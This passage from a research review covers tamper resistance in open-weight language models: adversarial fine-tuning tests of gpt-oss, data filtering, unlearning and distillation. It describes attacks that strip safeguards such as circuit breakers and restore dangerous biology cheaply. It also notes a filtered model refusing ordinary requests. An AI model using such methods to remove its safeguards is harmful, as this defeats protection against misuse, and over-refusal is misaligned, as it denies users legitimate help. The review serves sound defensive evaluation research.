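Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with others to decide whether the result was alarming. OpenAI's closed o3 model was below the company's "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1 model with a browser. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in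 laboratory protocols.

After the cybersecurity training, scores on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

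Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, so those models' worst-case abilities are probably higher than measured. The comparison therefore probably makes gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was, which is an error on the cautious side. But the tests may also understate what a better-equipped attacker could do. The training data were limited, the tools were basic, and nobody tried restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

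Wallace and colleagues themselves acknowledge a weakness in comparing a release with models already available. If every developer shows only that its model is at most slightly more dangerous than the last one, the small increases can add up to an unacceptable level of risk. Developers therefore also need an absolute limit on risk.

This kind of test doesn't measure tamper resistance, since OpenAI made no attempt to stop the training from working. It is useful because the decision to release doesn't have to depend on a safeguard holding.

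Other developers seem slow to adopt such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before release. Their review first circulated in 2025, so it is weak evidence about models released in 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating these tests as necessary before any open-weight release. Its example has the same design as OpenAI's study, covering biological and cyber misuse and using open and closed models for comparison.

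### What a credible claim should state

A claim that a model resists tampering should first state which types of attack the developer tested. At a minimum, the developer should test full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA, using harmful data, harmless data and a mixture of the two, and include at least one type of attack that was left out of the defence's training. The framework also lists methods other than fine-tuning, including distillation (training another model on the first one's outputs). A developer who tested only fine-tuning should limit the claim to fine-tuning.

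The attacker's budget includes the number of training steps, the amount of data and the number of settings tried. The number of settings matters because an attacker who can do one run can usually do 40. Results should be shown as a curve over the whole attack, which should continue until more training no longer makes the model more harmful.

The number of random seeds determines how much a failed attack proves. If each run has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that n independent runs all fail is

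$$(1-p)^n$$

An attack that succeeds 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing in all of five runs, so five failures don't rule out an attack that works nearly half the time. Ruling out a success rate above 10% with the same confidence takes about 30 runs, all of them failures. That would be expensive for every attack, but a developer could do it for the strongest few.

The capability floor is the least general ability that an attacked model must keep for the attack to count as a success. TamperBench measures the loss of ability from the defended model as released, so it doesn't count damage that the defence did earlier. If the floor were instead 90% of the undefended model's ability, Zephyr defended with VAA would be below it before any attack, at 64%, and the defence would pass automatically. The released model must therefore meet the floor before the attack too.

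A defended model should be compared with the same model without the defence, attacked with the same methods and the same amount of searching. Another model from the same family isn't a good enough comparison, because ordinary training also affects the result. In TamperBench, the chat version of Llama-3-8B was more harmful than its base model after malicious attacks, while the reverse was true for Qwen3-8B.

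A claim that met all these conditions might read as follows, with invented numbers: "The released model keeps 97% of the undefended model's accuracy on general tests. We attacked it with full-parameter fine-tuning and LoRA for up to 10,000 steps, with 40 combinations of settings for each method and 30 seeds for the strongest attacks. No copy that kept 90% of the undefended model's accuracy scored above 0.1 for harmfulness at any point. The undefended model passed 0.5 within 100 steps."

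## Is it safer to leave dangerous knowledge out than to guard it?

No test can cover every attack on a safeguard, so a developer might prefer to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. A safeguard that only hides the knowledge leaves it in the weights, where some change to the model may uncover it. If the model never learned the material, attackers have to find or write the data and train the model on it themselves.

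*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) report that, without doing any training, an attacker can weaken safeguards built to resist fine-tuning. A model that resists fine-tuning may therefore still contain the dangerous knowledge, which strengthens the case for leaving it out in the first place.

### How Deep Ignorance filtered the data

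O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the main test of the argument in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of all but one. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist of 6,178, which a language model extracted from papers on dual-use biology, meaning research that could help either medicine or weapons. This stage flagged 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in the final phase. In the second stage, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless. Even when O'Brien and colleagues used both stages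 on all the data, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

The blocklist is deliberately too broad and includes terms such as "bioinformatics". On a set of labelled documents, it flagged 98% of those with relevant dual-use content, but 56% of the documents it flagged had none.

O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with the WMDP biosecurity questions. They found that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second test, they never showed the model the four options together, and instead compared the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

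| Training data | Biosecurity, multiple choice | Biosecurity, answers scored separately | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly affected general ability. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, on predicting the last word of a passage, so it's probably not a benefit of the filter.

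The results for dangerous knowledge are less clear. When the answers were scored separately, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. But on the multiple-choice questions, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. That advantage may come partly from skill at multiple-choice exams and partly from biology that got through the filter.

### How the filtered models held up

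O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about dangerous biology for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran two attacks with full-parameter fine-tuning and two with LoRA. For comparison, they protected the unfiltered model with circuit breakers, alone and combined with latent adversarial training (LAT). Before any attack, these defences hid the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but the filtered models resisted fine-tuning for more than ten times as long.

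Fine-tuning on harmless text provides cleaner evidence, because such text can't teach a model biosecurity. It left the filtered models' biosecurity scores unchanged but soon undid the circuit breakers, so the model with circuit breakers must still have contained the knowledge.

The comparison has some gaps. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR because it is expensive and delicate to train, though in other researchers' tests it failed well before 10,000 steps. They also report the average result of their four attacks rather than the result of the strongest. The unfiltered model had fairly little biosecurity knowledge to begin with, since they stopped training it once it passed 50% on the standard biosecurity exam, while the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct in TAR's experiments scored 70.5%.

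The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping to make the real subject harder to learn. They had a language model rewrite the dangerous papers with errors, then added the results to the final training stage. This slowed relearning slightly at best, and often raised the model's biosecurity scores. They suspect that the false documents still made the model more familiar with the subject, which helped it guess.

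### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large obstacle in itself, since extra steps cost an attacker little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one full-parameter attack of this length costs about $50 in rented computing time, if the attacker already has suitable data.

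Data may be an attacker's main bottleneck. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and exam questions cost over $200,000 to make, and guess that a good training set could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The $200,000 includes the exam, which an attacker wouldn't need, but truly dangerous material should be harder to collect than WMDP's proxies. Nobody has measured how much of such material an attacker would need.

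Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering in a case where the missing data are easy to get. They trained protein language models, which learn to predict missing parts of protein sequences, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, which had three billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, cost $47 to $79, and did little damage to the model's other abilities. Filtering is evidently a weak safeguard when the missing data are easy to get.

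Two other studies from 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents, so a model could still learn from the rest of a page that mentioned a disease only in passing. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they removed whole documents, the factor was about 30.

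Their fine-tuning results are less favourable to ordinary filtering than those of *Deep Ignorance*. They measured how much medical text an attacker needs to make a model match the unfiltered one. When documents had been removed, the attacker needed only 1.5 times as much text as against the unlearning method RMU. When words and phrases had been removed, the attacker needed 13 times as much. The two studies differ in model size, subject, measure and the defence used for comparison, so it is hard to tell which difference matters most. But the results do show that the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* isn't a general property of filtering.

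Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their program takes one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed medical documents D_F:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L(\theta;\,D_F)$$

Here c sets the strength of the suppression. The suppression maximises cross-entropy, which tends to wreck a finished model but did little general damage when done between ordinary training steps. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text it took for each model to match the unfiltered one. In this study, RMU was applied on top of document filtering.

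| Parameters | Documents removed | Words and phrases removed | Documents removed, then RMU | Documents removed, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression made the attack 20 times as long, but it still took only two million tokens, about 0.01% of the number used in the model's original training. The attacker's target, matching the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles, was also easier than an exam, because a small sample of articles probably teaches a model much of their style and vocabulary.

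It is unclear whether filtering gets harder to undo as models grow. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need less fine-tuning relative to their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for one of their measures. All of these models are much smaller than the leading open-weight models. Casper and colleagues write that larger models learn more from each example and so might need stricter filters.

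### Where filtering doesn't help

A model can use knowledge it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each. The filtered models did well, as would a filtered model connected to a search engine. Circuit breakers largely prevented models from using the passages, and models with both filtering and circuit breakers withstood more kinds of attack than models with either alone. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and also supplied the passage.

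How much this matters depends on the task. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. But if the hard part is connecting many passages or applying them to a practical problem, a capable model could still help, even if it had to look up every fact.

Filtering also works poorly for behaviours that don't depend on rare facts, such as writing insults or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere.

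A filtered model may still need to learn to refuse questions about the missing subject, because otherwise it may invent an answer. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical words and phrases refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it didn't refuse other questions notably more often. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

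Useful and dangerous knowledge often overlap. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering alone raised the loss on medical exam answers by 1.27 and on answers in biology, a neighbouring subject, by 0.44, about a third as much. Filtering is probably harder still in cybersecurity, because defenders need to understand attacks. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate useful knowledge from dangerous knowledge. They also report that filtering has failed for some narrow scientific topics, and that the version OpenAI used for gpt-oss was ineffective. A model may also work out a missing fact from harmless documents that each contain part of it.

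The last problem is that mistakes in filtering can take a lot of computation to fix. Filtering adds little computation to a planned training run, but a gap in the filter may not show until training has finished. By O'Brien and colleagues' figures, retraining one of their models would take about 120 times as much computation as the filtering did. This makes it tempting to remove the knowledge from the finished model instead, if developers can tell whether it is really gone.

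### Was the knowledge removed or hidden?

A low exam score doesn't show whether a model has lost the facts it was trained to forget or still holds them. Retraining it on some of those facts and testing it on the rest can help distinguish the two. This test is called retraining on T, or RTT. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some of them doesn't help with the others. Birth years are a good choice because knowing one person's doesn't help a model work out another's.

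Suppose a hypothetical model scores 75% on four-option questions before unlearning and 27% after. If retraining it on some of the facts raises its accuracy on the rest to 70%, it has regained 90% of its original advantage over guessing (25%), so unlearning had hidden nearly all of the knowledge rather than removed it. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) gives a real example of this pattern, using a question about one person's birth year. The model answered wrongly after three standard unlearning methods and correctly after retraining, though a single four-option question is weak evidence by itself.

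If the answers don't return after retraining, the result is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may be gone or the retraining may have been too weak to recover it. In the same example, a model treated with RMU wrote unreadable text both before and after retraining, so its output gave no evidence of what it still knew.

Another approach is to compare the unlearned model with one that never saw the facts, but the result depends heavily on the wording of the questions. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), some unlearned models had suppressed particular sentences while retaining the facts. They matched the reference model on the phrasings used in training. On new phrasings of the same facts, their loss was on average 2.82 lower than the reference model's, which corresponds to about 17 times the probability for the correct answer.

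Even if a model answered every question exactly like one that had never learned a subject, that would not prove the knowledge was gone, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the predictions were almost identical, and did the same with a fresh model that started from random weights. When they fine-tuned the two copies on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it quickly, while the fresh one took about as long as the English-only model. The two copies had been giving practically the same answers, so the difference must come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights.

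### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

The fresh copy's slow relearning suggests a practical method. In distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's predictions by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Lee and colleagues first apply an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then distil it into a student that starts with random weights. The student learns from the teacher's predictions, so it doesn't pick up knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer appears in those predictions. In tests with Korean and with multiplication and division, the students relearned the missing skill far more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

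The knowledge has to be well suppressed in the teacher's outputs, because the student is trained to copy them. If the teacher still gives correct answers a slightly higher probability, the student will learn to do the same. This may be why distillation helped less after RMU in the arithmetic test. RMU had left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and 62% on the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% after maximising entropy.

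Distilling into random weights costs nearly as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model only partly and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise and β sets its scale. When α is 0, the student starts as the unlearned model, and when α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights. More damage made the student more resistant but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking every document.

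The results on dangerous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested it with the WMDP questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Relearning became slower in every case, but general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and usefulness. The researchers blame insufficient repair, since they could afford to distil on only 0.015% as much text as Gemma was originally trained on. A large developer could afford far more. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and for them, applying unlearning to the large model first would add little cost.
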